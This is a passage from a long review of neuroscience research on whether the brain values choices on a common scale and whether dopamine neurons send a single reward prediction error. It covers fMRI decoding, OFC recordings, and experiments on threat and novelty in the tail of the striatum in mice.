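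In 2013, researchers in Dublin and at the California Institute of Technology looked for a shared code in the fine pattern of activity within the vmPFC. People in a scanner bid up to €4 for an 80% chance of getting each of 120 items, divided equally among food, money and consumer goods. Each bid was compared with a randomly drawn price, and a winning bidder paid that price instead of the bid. Honest bidding was the best strategy, because someone willing to pay €3 might have to pay €3.50 if they bid €4, and might miss a chance to buy at €2.50 if they bid €2.

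The researchers removed the overall rise and fall of the signal, which earlier studies had used, and kept only the pattern. They trained a program to tell high bids from low bids in one category, then tested it on another. If the brain has a separate code for each category, a program trained on food should fail with money. In the upper part of the vmPFC, the program succeeded with all six combinations of training and test category. Lower down, in the medial OFC, the researchers found one region whose code worked only for food and another, further forward, whose code worked only for consumer goods, but they found no region with a code only for money.

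The brain therefore seems to use both kinds of code. It has to keep track of what each item is to work out its value, because thirst should make a soda worth more but not salted peanuts. However, the program only had to distinguish high bids from low ones, so its success does not show that a snack and a sum of money with the same price produce the same pattern. Participants also pressed a button for every bid except zero, so part of the pattern could have come from the movement. When the researchers left out the zero bids, they could detect the shared code only at a more lenient statistical threshold. But an earlier data set, in which every trial required a button press, also contained a shared code.

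Similar experiments have compared senses rather than goods. In *Common Sense in Choice*, Shuster and Levy (2018) offered people a choice between a safe option and a lottery, presented visually or aloud. A program trained on brain activity from one format could decode subjective value in the other. In *Modality-specific and modality-general representations of subjective value in frontal cortex*, Dang, Antono and colleagues (2024) report both value codes shared across the senses and codes specific to each sense.

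### Dopamine and the worth of different rewards

If an animal learns about juice and food from the same prediction error, its brain must first value both on one scale. Researchers can therefore record from dopamine neurons to test whether choice and learning use the same scale.

Armin Lak, William Stauffer and Schultz published such a test in 2014. They had monkeys choose between different types of reward and ranked the rewards by preference. According to *Reward and value coding by dopamine neurons in non-human primates*, dopamine responses followed this ranking even when the rewards did not differ in amount, expected value or delay. The same review reports that the responses shrink when a reward is delayed or when the experimenters add something bitter. The neurons thus seem to compute their error from a reward's value to the animal rather than its physical amount.

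*Dopamine neurons encode trial-by-trial subjective reward value in an auction-like task* extended this work to two monkeys, which bid for rewards in an auction like the one in the human experiment. The bids let the researchers estimate what a reward was worth on a single trial, without averaging over many choices. They recorded from 268 neurons that they classified as dopaminergic. The first part of each response only signaled that a cue had appeared, but the second part rose and fell with the reward's subjective value from trial to trial.

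But not every dopamine neuron follows subjective value alone. *Reward Bases* reanalyses recordings from an animal that received different amounts of juice and banana. The animal preferred the largest amount of each to every other outcome, so a single reward prediction error should have been positive for both cues that predicted them. One neuron responded only to subjective value, but others were sensitive to the type of reward. The researchers recorded one of the type-sensitive neurons on the same day as the pure value neuron, so a change in the animal's preferences cannot explain the difference. Dopamine neurons may reflect a common scale on average while individual neurons carry more specific signals.

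### Can the brain choose without a common scale?

Hayden and Niv accept that a brain can work out what things are worth when it needs to, but deny that it normally does so in order to choose. They argue that many choices don't require it. Between an orange and a car, someone who is very thirsty can take the orange, and someone who has to travel can take the car, without calculating what both are worth. When options are more alike, people can use heuristics, which are rules that settle a choice without weighing everything. For example, they can compare the options on the most important feature, and go on to the next only if the difference is too small to matter.

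Another is to pick the option that wins on the most features. Suppose someone is choosing between three flats, A, B and C. A is the cheapest, then B, then C. C has the best location, then A, then B. B is the largest, then C, then A. A beats B on rent and location, B beats C on rent and size, and C beats A on location and size. These choices form a circle, so no common scale could have produced them. People do make circular choices in carefully designed experiments. Most choices are transitive, but in ordinary life this rule and a common scale would often lead to the same choice, so transitive choices do not show which one the brain uses. Hayden and Niv add that people in laboratory studies prefer to look up one feature for every option before moving on to the next feature. That fits comparing features better than working out each option's total worth in turn.

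Hayden and Niv also describe how a system can produce signals that correlate with worth without calculating it. A swarm of honeybees chooses a new home by sending out scouts. Possible sites differ in about 20 respects, such as size, wind and safety from predators, but each scout checks only three or four, badly, and signals its rough estimate to the other bees. The sites compete for followers, and support for a site attracts more support, until one site wins. An observer could find many signals in the swarm that correlate with how good a site is, even though no bee has worked out the site's overall worth.

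The same could be true of the OFC. In an early experiment by Tremblay and Schultz, OFC neurons responded weakly to a reward when the alternative was better and strongly when the alternative was worse. Hayden and Niv take this as a sign that the neurons represent a preference between the options. If so, the comparison has already happened by the time the neurons respond, so they cannot be supplying the values being compared. Hayden and Niv also cite experiments in which monkeys saw two offers one after the other. Neurons responded to the second offer according to the difference between the two, and even their response to the first reflected how likely the monkey was to choose it.

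Padoa-Schioppa and Cai explain the early result by range adaptation. A neuron must spread its limited range of firing rates over the range of offers available. An offer worth 2 would produce the maximum response when offers go up to 2, but only a fifth of the full increase when they go up to 10. In the recordings, OFC neurons did adapt in this way, and offer value cells used the same range of firing rates whether or not the monkey preferred their juice. If the cells encoded preference, the range should have differed between the two juices, so this result favours range adaptation.

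Because of range adaptation, if one juice is available in amounts worth up to 2 and another in amounts worth up to 10, equal firing would represent very different values. *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* reports that changing the range of offers does not change monkeys' preferences, and concludes that the circuit corrects for the adaptation before the choice. The firing rate of an offer value cell is therefore a common currency only when the rest of the circuit corrects for the range.

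Hayden and Niv also suggest that OFC neurons might represent the identity of the options rather than their value. Most OFC neurons show no relationship with subjective value, while some fire more for better options and others fire less. If each neuron fired more for certain options regardless of their value, an experiment with only three or four options would produce this mixture by chance. To rule this out, they propose testing whether values add. If neurons represent value, two offers of 0.1 millilitres that the monkey has never seen together should produce about the same activity as one offer of 0.2 millilitres. As far as they knew in 2021, nobody had done this test.

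Experiments with bundles, in which each option contains amounts of two rewards, come close to testing whether goods share one scale of value. *Orbitofrontal cortex neurons*, a summary from Schultz's laboratory, describes a neuron that responded similarly to two bundles that the monkey liked equally but that contained different amounts of juice. It responded more strongly to a better bundle, even one with less of one of the juices. Human fMRI signals in the midbrain, striatum and medial orbitofrontal cortex (OFC) follow the same pattern. In *Reward-specific satiety affects subjective value signals in orbitofrontal cortex*, Pastor-Bernier, Stasiak and Schultz (2021) let monkeys drink until they had tired of one reward more than the other. As the monkeys' choices shifted, so did the responses of their OFC neurons.

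These results are hard to explain if the neurons only identify the options, since bundles with different contents produced similar responses. But the results don't meet the test of addition, because a neuron that ranked the bundles without representing how far apart they were would also respond equally to equally good bundles.

A further objection is that some algorithms learn what to do without learning what each action is worth. In an actor-critic system, the critic predicts reward and computes prediction errors, and the actor uses those errors to make actions more or less likely. If four actions yield 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice, the actor may end up with strengths of 0, 0, 1 and 0. It then always takes the third action, which is an optimal policy, but its strengths no longer show that the fourth action is just as good or that the second is better than the first.

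Hayden and Niv see signs of such learning in an experiment by Palminteri and colleagues. People learned which of two options brought rewards more often, and separately which of two others brought punishments less often. When later asked to choose between the worse of the rewarding options and the better of the punishing ones, they tended to choose the punishing one. They seem to have learned only which option was better in each pair. A learner that gave every option a number, but scored each outcome against the average for its pair, would make the same mistake. Those numbers wouldn't be comparable across pairs, so the experiment counts against a fixed common scale under either explanation.

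### Changing choices with electrical stimulation

In 2020, Sébastien Ballesta, Padoa-Schioppa and colleagues tested whether activity in the OFC affects choices or is only a by-product of them, by stimulating the OFC of monkeys as they chose between drinks in varying amounts. *New Insight Into How Brain Neurons Influence Choices*, from Neuroscience News, lists lemonade, peppermint tea, kiwi punch and salted water among the drinks. A weak current raised the subjective value of the offers and biased the monkeys' choices in a predictable direction. A stronger current disrupted their judgement of the drinks and made their choices more erratic. *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices* reports a later experiment in which weak stimulation disrupted the comparison between offers without altering the value of either one.

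These experiments answer part of Hayden and Niv's case. Signals in the OFC help determine which drink a monkey chooses, so they can't all be consequences of the choice. But stimulating a neuron that represented preference, or drew attention to one of the drinks, could also bias choices. The monkeys also chose only between drinks, so the experiments do not show that the same neurons would represent the values of a drink and a chance to rest on one scale.

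Hayden and Niv raise a deeper problem, which is that a signal for value is hard to tell from one for preference. Researchers infer subjective value from choices, so anything that affects choices will correlate with it. They could separate value from preference only where an animal's choices depart from what the options are worth to it, and they would then need another way to measure that worth.

*Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices* (2022) offers a partial way round this. Monkeys chose between the same kinds of juice, with the two offers shown either together or one after the other. When the offers came in sequence, the monkeys chose less accurately and favoured both the second offer and the juice they generally preferred. Neural recordings linked the loss of accuracy to weaker offer value signals. The bias towards the second offer arose during the comparison,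 and the bias towards the preferred juice arose later still. A choice can thus change without a matching change in the offer value signal. The study still measured value from choices, but from choices made under different conditions.

### A scale for choosing and a scale for learning

Some critics doubt that a common scale is possible even in principle. In *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, Walasek and Brown (2023) imagine a university choosing between two job candidates. One has a better citation score (62 against 40), and the other has better teaching ratings (7 out of 10 against 4). The university can compare them as researchers or as teachers, but Walasek and Brown argue that there is no further scale for weighing 22 points of citation score against 3 points of teaching. In their account, the standard people use to compare options depends on their current goals. This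 would explain why preferences change with the situation, although they acknowledge that it is hard to prove a universal scale does not exist.

Sripada replies that changing preferences do not rule out a common scale in the brain. Suppose that candidate A has the better personality and candidate B the better work ethic, and that each wins half the time. Adding a third candidate who closely resembles A takes wins mainly from A. No fixed set of utilities can explain this, but a gradual process of comparison can. B gains whenever the chooser attends to work ethic, while A and the newcomer both gain whenever the chooser attends to personality. B therefore still wins about half the time, and the other two about a quarter each. In this model, the chooser adds up all the gains on one scale, and preferences change because attention shifts. The example shows that changing preferences are compatible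 with a common scale, but it gives no independent evidence that the scale exists.

Sripada concedes more about heuristics. Someone who follows a heuristic does not choose between the options directly by their value. But people have to choose which heuristic to use, and Sripada cites experiments in which they seemed to learn this by weighing accuracy against time and effort. The common scale would then apply to ways of deciding instead of to the options themselves. This is much weaker than claiming that a brain must put an apple and an hour's rest on one scale to choose between them.

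The evidence supports the common-currency claim for some choices. When monkeys choose between drinks, OFC neurons represent the offers on something close to a single scale, and changing the neurons' activity changes the choice. Human imaging suggests that the brain uses a similar scale for food, money and consumer goods, alongside more specific codes. *The orbitofrontal cortex, food reward, body weight and obesity* combines the two by proposing that rewards share a common scale without being converted into a common currency, so that each reward keeps its identity and only the strengths are comparable. But nobody has shown that every choice depends on a common scale, and the work on heuristics suggests that many do not.

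Even if every choice depended on a single scale of value, the broadcast claim would remain open, because a brain could learn separate predictions for food and water and combine them only when it chooses. Sripada's reply to the argument from actor-critic learning shows that the reverse is also possible. The actor has no scale of value when it selects an action, but the critic still trains it with a single number that adds up rewards of every kind. Sripada counts this number as a common currency that operates during learning. Studies of choice cannot test this claim about the teaching signal. To test it, researchers have to compare the signals that different dopamine neurons send.

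## Dopamine neurons that respond to different things, 2009 to 2026

### Juice and air puffs

If every dopamine neuron sent the same reward prediction error, a cue for something unpleasant should make all of them fire less. *Two types of dopamine neuron distinctly convey positive and negative motivational signals* (Matsumoto and Hikosaka, 2009) tested this in two monkeys. In some blocks of trials, the monkeys saw one of three pictures, which predicted apple juice with 100, 50 or 0% probability. In other blocks, the pictures predicted a puff of air to the face with the same probabilities. The monkeys licked more as juice became more likely and blinked more as the air puff became more likely, so they had learned what the pictures meant.

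The researchers recorded from 103 neurons that they classified as dopaminergic. The picture that always preceded an air puff inhibited 24 of them, excited 38 and had no significant effect on 41. The inhibited neurons behaved as the standard theory predicts. On average they fired most for the picture that always preceded juice and least for the one that always preceded an air puff, as if their firing rate placed both outcomes on one scale from good to bad. The excited neurons fired more as either juice or an air puff became more likely, so their signal alone could not distinguish a good outcome from a bad one.

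The air puff itself, however, inhibited 47 neurons and excited only 11 when it came without warning. In both groups, the response shrank as the air puff became more predictable, as a prediction error should. But a prediction error should also reverse when an expected event doesn't happen. The inhibited neurons tended to show this reversal, whereas the excited neurons did not respond when an expected air puff was missing.

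Neurons excited by the air-puff picture tended to lie higher and further to the side, in the part of the substantia nigra that mainly projects to the dorsal striatum. Neurons inhibited by it lay lower and closer to the midline, some of them in the VTA, which mainly projects to the ventral striatum. This may be why Eshel and colleagues, who recorded only in the lateral VTA, later found no separate group of neurons for unpleasant events.

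Matsumoto and Hikosaka suggested that the excited neurons signal motivational salience, or how much an event matters to the animal, whether good or bad. The neurons' responses to a picture were related to how quickly the monkey looked at it, but only after the picture had come to predict something. In *Dopamine in motivational control*, Bromberg-Martin, Matsumoto and Hikosaka (2010) added alerting events to the things dopamine neurons signal. In the original paper, Matsumoto and Hikosaka were cautious about the two types, since many neurons belonged to neither and a neuron's type could depend on whether it was classified by its response to the picture or to the air puff.

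As in Bayer and Glimcher's sample, a neuron had to respond to unexpected reward to count as dopaminergic, so the study could not have found dopamine neurons that don't respond to reward. Such neurons seem to exist. Northwestern Medicine's *New Insights Into Dopamine with Raj Awatramani, PhD, and Daniel Dombeck, PhD* describes a genetic subtype that fires when the body moves but does not respond to reward.

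### Mice in a virtual maze

Earlier studies had linked dopamine to movement, position and choice, but mostly one at a time. Engelhard, Finkelstein and colleagues (2019) studied them together in *Specialized coding of sensory, motor and cognitive variables in VTA dopamine neurons*. Mice with their heads held still ran on a ball to move along a virtual corridor, where white towers appeared on the left and right. They earned a drop of water if they turned at the end towards the side with more towers, which they did on about 78% of trials. The researchers recorded 303 dopamine neurons in 20 mice through a lens implanted above the VTA, using two-photon imaging, which can pick out the calcium signals of single neurons. All but 11 of the neurons were in the VTA.

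The activity of 284 neurons varied with at least one of the following:

| What the activity varied with | When | Neurons | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed, acceleration or view angle | In the corridor | 137 | 45% |
| Whether the previous trial earned water | In the corridor | 95 | 31% |
| Position | In the corridor | 91 | 30% |
| The towers | In the corridor | 77 | 25% |
| Whether the coming choice would be correct | In the corridor | 69 | 23% |
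| Water or no water | At the end | 232 | 77% |

While the mice were in the corridor, most neurons responded mainly to one of these variables, and the neurons fell into five clusters accordingly. Neighbouring neurons were more likely to belong to the same cluster. When the outcome arrived, the neurons' responses became much more alike, and most neurons responded more strongly to water than to its absence. They also responded more to water after a difficult trial, or when the previous trial had ended in an error, as they should if the mouse expected less. This effect appeared in four of the five clusters but was small, with a standardised difference of about 0.1 in the typical neuron.

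The neurons were also less specialised than the clusters might suggest. Together, the measured variables explained only about 26% of the variation in a neuron's activity. When Engelhard and colleagues added the activity of other neurons recorded at the same time, the figure rose to about 51%. The neurons therefore shared much activity that the task variables did not explain, perhaps because of common inputs or electrical coupling. Supporters of the broadcast claim had pointed to this kind of coordination.

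A neuron tuned to position or speed may still be signaling reward. Activity that ramps up as a mouse moves along a corridor could reflect the approach of water. *Midbrain dopamine neurons signal phasic and ramping reward prediction error during goal-directed navigation* interprets such ramps as prediction errors, based on experiments in which mice searched a virtual corridor for a hidden reward zone. A later model explains Engelhard's data as reward prediction errors that different neurons compute from different features of the maze.

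### Grouping neurons by their targets

If neurons with different targets send different signals, neurons that share a target should respond more alike than neurons that share a location. Avvisati, Kaufmann and colleagues recorded 52 neurons in mice that had learned that a tone always preceded a reward (*Distributional coding of associative learning in discrete populations of midbrain dopamine neurons*, 2024). They labelled each neuron after recording it to confirm that it was dopaminergic and find its exact location. The activity of 16 neurons varied with reward, 17 with licking, 9 with the tone and 8 with other movements. Some neurons belonged to several groups, and 20 belonged to none.

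Neurons in the VTA and the substantia nigra gave nearly identical responses on average. Avvisati and colleagues then used each neuron's location and the proteins it contained to infer which part of the striatum it supplied. As the standard theory predicts for a fully expected reward, neurons that probably supplied the dorsomedial striatum did not fire more when the reward came. Those that probably supplied the ventrolateral striatum responded strongly to the reward but not to the tone. Neurons assigned to the core of the nucleus accumbens responded a few hundred milliseconds late, while the mice were still licking.

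Each group was small (10 neurons for the dorsomedial striatum), and the neurons' targets were inferred. But the researchers also measured calcium signals from dopamine axons in the four target areas of four other mice and found largely the same differences at the time of reward. Axons in the two lateral areas responded clearly to the fully expected reward, while those in the dorsomedial striatum and accumbens core barely responded.

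The title's "distributional coding" refers partly to this uneven spread of signals across populations of neurons. The paper also connects the term with distributional reinforcement learning, and suggests that the groups differ in how optimistic their neurons' reward predictions are and in how much that optimism varies. The researchers fitted a model of this type to their recordings. In the model, the neurons supplying the lateral areas consistently predict too little reward, so even a reward that always comes leaves a positive error. On this reading, the groups differ in how well they predict, but all of their errors are still about reward. The experiment could not test the idea fully, because the reward was always the same and always arrived.

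### Schultz's reply: detection before value

Schultz, who had helped found the standard account, answered the finding about air puffs by noting that the picture that predicted an air puff excited 37% of the neurons, while the air puff itself excited only 11%. The air puff is both more unpleasant and more salient than the picture, so neither quality explains why the picture excited more neurons. *Updating dopamine reward signals* calls such responses "false aversive activations" and suggests that the neurons respond to the picture because it resembles pictures that predict reward.

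The review cites two experiments in support. In one, a picture that predicted something unpleasant excited 65% of dopamine neurons when another picture predicted reward, but fewer than 15% when a sound predicted reward. In the other, researchers lowered the overall probability of reward from 75% to 25%, and the share of neurons excited by unrewarded stimuli fell from 63% to 1%.

Schultz (2016) developed this into a general account in which each phasic response has two components. The neuron first detects an event, then responds to its value. The detection response is brief and begins within about 100 milliseconds. It is larger for stimuli that are more physically intense, are new, resemble a reward or appear where rewards are common. Only the value response is a full reward prediction error. The two responses are hard to separate when an animal can recognise a stimulus at once, but they occur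 at distinct times when recognition takes longer. When monkeys had to judge which way a cloud of dots was moving to know how likely a reward was, the value response came 150 to 200 milliseconds after the detection response.

According to Schultz, dopamine neurons produce the detection response to every unidentified stimulus because it could be a reward. An animal that reacts early may reach food before its competitors, and it can cancel the reaction a fraction of a second later if there is no food. Neurons in visual areas of the cortex also respond to the presence of an object before they distinguish a target from a distractor.

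This account explains many of the responses to unpleasant cues, but some are harder to explain. Matsumoto and Hikosaka's excited neurons responded more when an air puff was more likely, but a response that occurs before the animal recognizes the cue should not depend on that likelihood. Schultz's 2013 review suggests that a few strongly responding neurons may have produced this pattern in the average. Timing also does not always distinguish a response to detecting a cue from a response to its value. *Emergence of visually-evoked reward expectation signals in dopamine neurons via the superior colliculus in V1 lesioned monkeys* points out that when a monkey can tell cues apart by where a light appears, the dopamine response can reflect value from its start, at around 100 milliseconds.

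By 2019, Schultz was applying the argument to unpleasant events as well as their cues. Air puffs, loud sounds and foot shocks have a strong physical impact. Bitter quinine is also unpleasant, but its impact is weak, and it did not activate the dopamine neurons that responded to the other events. Schultz concluded that these neurons do not code general negative value. Some responses might also reflect relief that a threat has passed, which is rewarding. But he allowed that researchers may finally have found neurons specialised for certain threats, including some that project to the tail of the striatum.

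Schultz conceded more about movement, accepting that many dopamine neurons change their activity when an animal moves. But he argued that these changes are slower and smaller than the reward response, and that they accompany large movements rather than control particular muscles. An animal that expects a reward also tends to be more aroused and to move faster, so researchers can easily mistake one of these variables for another. Even so, he doubted that the dopamine system has only one function. This left a narrower version of the original view, in which the reward prediction error is dopamine's most prominent fast signal and most of the neurons share it.

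### Two ingredients in different proportions

Bouchard, Boutin and colleagues tested whether detection and value could account for differences between brain regions in *Region-specific weighting of sensory intensity and reward prediction error by dopamine signals* (2026). They measured dopamine simultaneously in four regions in each of seven mice: the dorsal striatum and lateral nucleus accumbens, both in the striatum, and the medial prefrontal cortex and basolateral amygdala. The mice first learned that a tone predicted water. The researchers then sometimes gave water without the tone, withheld the water after the tone, or delivered an air puff, either alone or in place of the expected water.

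A missing reward lowered dopamine in both striatal regions, as the standard theory predicts. The air puff raised dopamine in all four regions, even though it made the mice lick less for the next reward. To explain this, Bouchard and colleagues modelled each response as a weighted sum:

dopamine response = a × sensory intensity + b × RPE.

The weight on intensity, a, did not differ significantly between regions, but the weight on RPE, b, was larger in the striatum. Some invented numbers show how this works. Let the air puff have an intensity of 1 and an RPE of −1, and let unexpected water have an intensity of 0.3 and an RPE of 1. If a is 1 everywhere, and b is 0.5 in the striatum and 0.1 in the prefrontal cortex, the model gives:

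| Region | Response to air puff | Response to water |
|---|---|---|
| Striatum | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8 |
| Prefrontal cortex | 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 | 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4 |

Dopamine rises for the air puff in both regions, but in the striatum it rises more for water. The mice showed the same pattern.

A separate test with drops of water from 0.3 to 10 microlitres supported the difference in b. Dopamine increased with drop size in all four regions, but less consistently in the prefrontal cortex and amygdala. The sensory component came about 50 milliseconds before the RPE component, in keeping with Schultz's sequence.

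The evidence for the sensory component is weaker. The researchers assumed that the air puff was physically stronger than a drop of water, and their model gave each stimulus a fixed intensity. But the air puff is also more unpleasant, so a response to danger could be mistaken for a response to intensity. Varying the strength of a neutral stimulus, as the researchers varied the size of the reward, would separate the two. The model also has trouble explaining why dopamine rose in the prefrontal cortex and amygdala when the expected water failed to come, since a missing drop has no physical intensity and its RPE is negative.

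Two ingredients may not be enough. Murray, Amjad and colleagues (2026), in *Striatal dopamine signals internal states related to behavioral performance over prolonged timescales*, recorded dopamine at 37 sites in the striatum of two monkeys that earned juice by looking at targets. The monkeys' success rates drifted up and down over tens of trials. Dopamine responses tended to be larger when success rates were high, especially in the caudate nucleus, the part of the dorsal striatum most involved in eye movements. This relationship remained in 65 of 69 recordings after the researchers removed the part of the signal that their estimate of RPE could explain. Dopamine was also more strongly related to the monkeys' future success than to their past success, so it wasn't simply reflecting recent rewards. Because the study didn't manipulate dopamine, it can't show whether dopamine sustained the monkeys'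 performance or changed along with it.

### Targets, inputs and content

Dopamine neurons can have different targets without contradicting either the broadcast claim or the one-reward claim. The broadcast claim fails only if the signals differ in more than strength, because Eshel's neurons differed greatly in strength and their signals were still scaled copies of one another. Bouchard found that dopamine rose more for water than for an air puff in the striatum, but more for the air puff in the prefrontal cortex. Scaling a signal cannot reverse that order, so this is strong evidence against one signal for the whole brain. A common signal within the striatum is more plausible, because dopamine in Bouchard's two main striatal regions tended to rise and fall together even between events, but Avvisati's finer divisions are evidence against that too.

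Dopamine neurons may also differ in their inputs. A neuron that receives information about position and one that receives information about speed could send different errors about the same drop of water, like the two circuits in the rat that learned about a tone and a light. That would contradict the broadcast claim but not the one-reward claim. This explanation fits Engelhard's results at least as well as the idea that some neurons signal movement for its own sake.

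A dopamine signal can contradict the one-reward claim only if it is a prediction error about something other than reward. A response to the force of an air puff is not a prediction error, and neither is a slow change that follows a monkey's performance. Matsumoto and Hikosaka's excited neurons come closer to signaling one, because they responded less to an air puff that the monkey expected. But they did not respond when an expected air puff failed to come. A brain could learn to expect air puffs from their signal alone, but it would need another signal to learn to stop expecting them. The evidence against the one-reward claim would be stronger if dopamine rose and fell with errors about something other than reward, in an animal that learned from those errors.

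## Dopamine and learning about threat, 2017 to 2026

The best evidence for a second teaching signal comes from the tail of the striatum. Dopamine there rises when a mouse encounters an air puff, a loud noise or an unfamiliar object, and mice that lose this dopamine no longer learn to avoid some of these things. Most of the experiments come from one group at Harvard University, which had earlier traced the unusual inputs to the dopamine neurons that supply the tail.

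### Responses to new odours

Menegas, Babayan and colleagues (2017), in *Opposite initialization to novel cues in dopamine signaling*, used fibre photometry to record from dopamine axons while mice learned about odours. Each odour was followed by a drop of water, an air puff, a quiet tone or nothing. The first time a mouse smelled a new odour, dopamine activity rose strongly in the tail of the striatum but did not change in the ventral striatum. The tail response then shrank over about 30 presentations. In previously untrained mice, the ventral striatum developed a response to water-predicting odours only after two weeks of training.

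These results do not fit the idea that dopamine neurons respond to new things because those things might bring reward. On that view, an animal gives every new thing a high value at first and lowers it when no reward follows. Dopamine follows the reward prediction error most closely in the ventral striatum, so it should have responded to novelty there, but it did not.

The tail signal had some features of a prediction error. It rose less for an air puff or tone that an odour had predicted than for an unexpected one. Odours that predicted either one also produced larger responses than odours that predicted nothing. But dopamine activity did not dip when an expected air puff or tone failed to come. The excited neurons that Matsumoto and Hikosaka recorded in monkeys did not show this dip either.

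Dopamine in the tail also responded to water in this study, so the paper's reviewers asked whether the signal was the size of the reward prediction error, regardless of sign, plus a bonus for novelty. In the reply published with *Opposite initialization to novel cues in dopamine signaling in ventral and posterior*, the researchers preferred to call it a general salience prediction error, meaning an error about how noticeable an event is. They pointed out that a 55-decibel tone, barely louder than the room, produced about as large a response as water did in thirsty mice, but conceded that the reviewers could be right if mice found new odours and quiet tones slightly unpleasant. Watabe-Uchida and Uchida (2019) later reported in *Multiple Dopamine Systems* that the response to water shrank when the experimenters masked the sound of the water arriving, so it was partly a response to noise.

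### Air puffs, bitter water and smaller drops

The group then tested whether mice learn from this signal (Menegas, Akiti and colleagues, 2018, *Dopamine neurons projecting to the posterior striatum reinforce avoidance of threatening stimuli*). Mice chose between two ports that gave water. The researchers made one port worse by adding an air puff, making the water bitter or giving less of it, and normal mice came to favour the other port in each case. In some mice, the researchers destroyed the dopamine neurons that supply the tail of the striatum. These mice no longer avoided the port with the air puff, but they still learned to avoid the port that gave bitter water or less water.

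The recordings showed the same division. Dopamine activity in the tail of the striatum rose with the strength of an air puff or sound, but did not respond to a bitter taste or a missing reward. In the ventral striatum, dopamine activity fell in response to air puffs, bitter tastes and missing rewards. The mice without tail dopamine presumably still had this drop in the ventral striatum after an air puff, but it was not enough to make them avoid the port.

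When the researchers stimulated dopamine axons in the ventral striatum as a mouse drank at one port, the mouse chose that port more often, whereas stimulating those in the tail of the striatum made it choose the port less often. Because the stimulation came after the choice, it could affect the next choice only if the mouse had learned from it. *Corticonigral projections recruit substantia nigra pars lateralis dopaminergic neurons for auditory threat* cites another experiment in which inhibiting dopamine axons in the tail of the striatum reduced fear responses to sounds.

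The group also gave the mice an unfamiliar object. Normal mice approached it carefully and retreated quickly, and often kept doing this for more than ten minutes. Mice without tail dopamine behaved the same way at first, but after a few minutes they stayed near the object much longer on each visit. In other mice, stimulating dopamine axons in the tail made visits to a familiar object short again, and they stayed short after the stimulation ended.

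Siciliano, Mills and Tye (2018), in *Double threat in striatal dopamine signaling*, suggest that the tail of the striatum responds to events that could mean imminent bodily harm. A loud noise or a rush of air may come from an approaching predator, which the animal has to escape at once. Bitter water and a missing reward are reasons to change plans, but not to flee.

### A prediction error for threat

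Akiti, Tsutsui-Kimura and colleagues (2022) developed these findings into a model in *Striatal dopamine explains novelty-induced behavioral dynamics and individual variability in threat prediction*. They placed a new object, usually toy building blocks, in the corner of an arena 60 centimetres wide and tracked each mouse's nose and tail. All 26 mice first approached with their tails behind them, ready to retreat. Some later relaxed and exposed their tails to the object, while others never did. Mice that already knew the object from their home cage relaxed quickly. Quick relaxation was also more common among mice without dopamine in the tail of the striatum.

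The model is TD learning with threat in place of reward:

error = h + γT(next) − T(now)

Here h is the threat the mouse actually meets, and T is its threat prediction, which the error corrects at the learning rate α as before. The mouse avoids the object if T rises above a fixed threshold. Akiti and colleagues first simulated an object that was always threatening. T then rose until it levelled off, so this version could not explain why many mice eventually relaxed.

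In the second version, the object is harmless, but the mouse's threat prediction for it starts above zero. Akiti and colleagues call this starting value a shaping bonus, a machine learning term for an initial guess that speeds up learning without changing its final result. They propose that the value depends on how physically intense the object is, and that the first dopamine response in the tail reflects this value.

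As an example with invented numbers, suppose a bold mouse starts with a threat prediction of 8 for the object and a timid mouse starts with 16. On the way to the object, each mouse passes a nearby point where its threat prediction starts at 0. Let h = 0, γ = 1 and α = 0.25, and suppose a mouse stays away once its prediction at the nearby point exceeds 5.

When the timid mouse first reaches the object, the error is 0 + 16 − 0 = 16, so the prediction at the nearby point rises to 4. When the mouse leaves unharmed, the error is 0 + 0 − 16 = −16, so the prediction for the object falls to 12. On the second visit, the error when it reaches the object is 12 − 4 = 8. The prediction at the nearby point rises to 6, and the mouse stops visiting.

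| Visit | Bold mouse: prediction for the object before the visit | Bold mouse: prediction nearby after the visit | Timid mouse: prediction for the object before the visit | Timid mouse: prediction nearby after the visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 2 | 16 | 4 |
| 2 | 6 | 3 | 12 | 6 (stops visiting) |
| 3 | 4.5 | 3.4 | – | – |
| 5 | 2.5 | 3.2 | – | – |
| 10 | 0.6 | 1.5 | – | – |

The bold mouse grows warier for a few visits and then relaxes. The timid mouse stops approaching the object, so it never learns that the object is harmless. Ordinary learning about a harmless object can therefore produce a lasting fear of new things. The full model also includes the mouse's uncertainty about its prediction, which explains why mice were briefly cautious even around a familiar object in an unexpected place.

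Recordings from 15 mice matched the model in two ways. Mice with larger dopamine responses in the tail of the striatum spent less time near the object and took longer to expose their tails. After the researchers controlled for the number of visits, dopamine was still related to how a mouse approached next time but not to how it was approaching at that moment, as expected of a teaching signal.

However, Akiti and colleagues showed that the range of behaviour they saw could also come from a different model, in which the tail signals salience and too much salience causes avoidance. Their threat model also needs negative errors, such as the −16 in the example, for fear to fade, but the 2017 recordings showed no dip when an expected air puff failed to come. Watabe-Uchida and Uchida argue that the missing dip is an adaptation, because an animal that forgot a danger too quickly might not survive.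 This may explain why mice unlearn threats slowly, but not how they unlearn them.

### A monster between the mouse and the water

In these experiments, the mice had little to gain by facing the threat. Tsutsui-Kimura, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Dopamine in the tail of the striatum facilitates avoidance in threat–reward conflicts*, added a reward for facing it. Thirsty mice left a shelter to fetch water from an open arena. In some sessions, a "monster" object, which never hurt the mice, stood at the far end. When a mouse crossed an invisible line, the monster moved back and forth with a loud noise until the mouse returned to the shelter.

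All 24 mice crossed the line the first time, and most then fled without reaching the water. During the first day, they increasingly turned back before the line. Over later sessions they reached the water more often, but they still returned to the shelter faster than when there was no monster. They seemed to have learned to tolerate the monster without deciding that it was safe.

Dopamine in the tail of the striatum rose when the monster charged but did not respond to water. In the neighbouring dorsolateral striatum, which the researchers recorded in only three mice, dopamine rose in response to water but not to the monster. The tail response was larger in mice that avoided the monster more, and it shrank as the mice got used to the monster.

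The researchers then destroyed the dopamine neurons supplying the tail of the striatum in six mice and compared them with six controls. The mice without these neurons reached the water on their first trial with the monster and avoided the monster less over three days. They collected water normally when there was no monster, and they hurried back from the monster as fast as the controls, so they had noticed it. In a larger set of 18 mice, those with damage further back in the striatum avoided the monster less. Mice given a drug that raised dopamine in the tail began to avoid a small monster that most untreated mice ignored.

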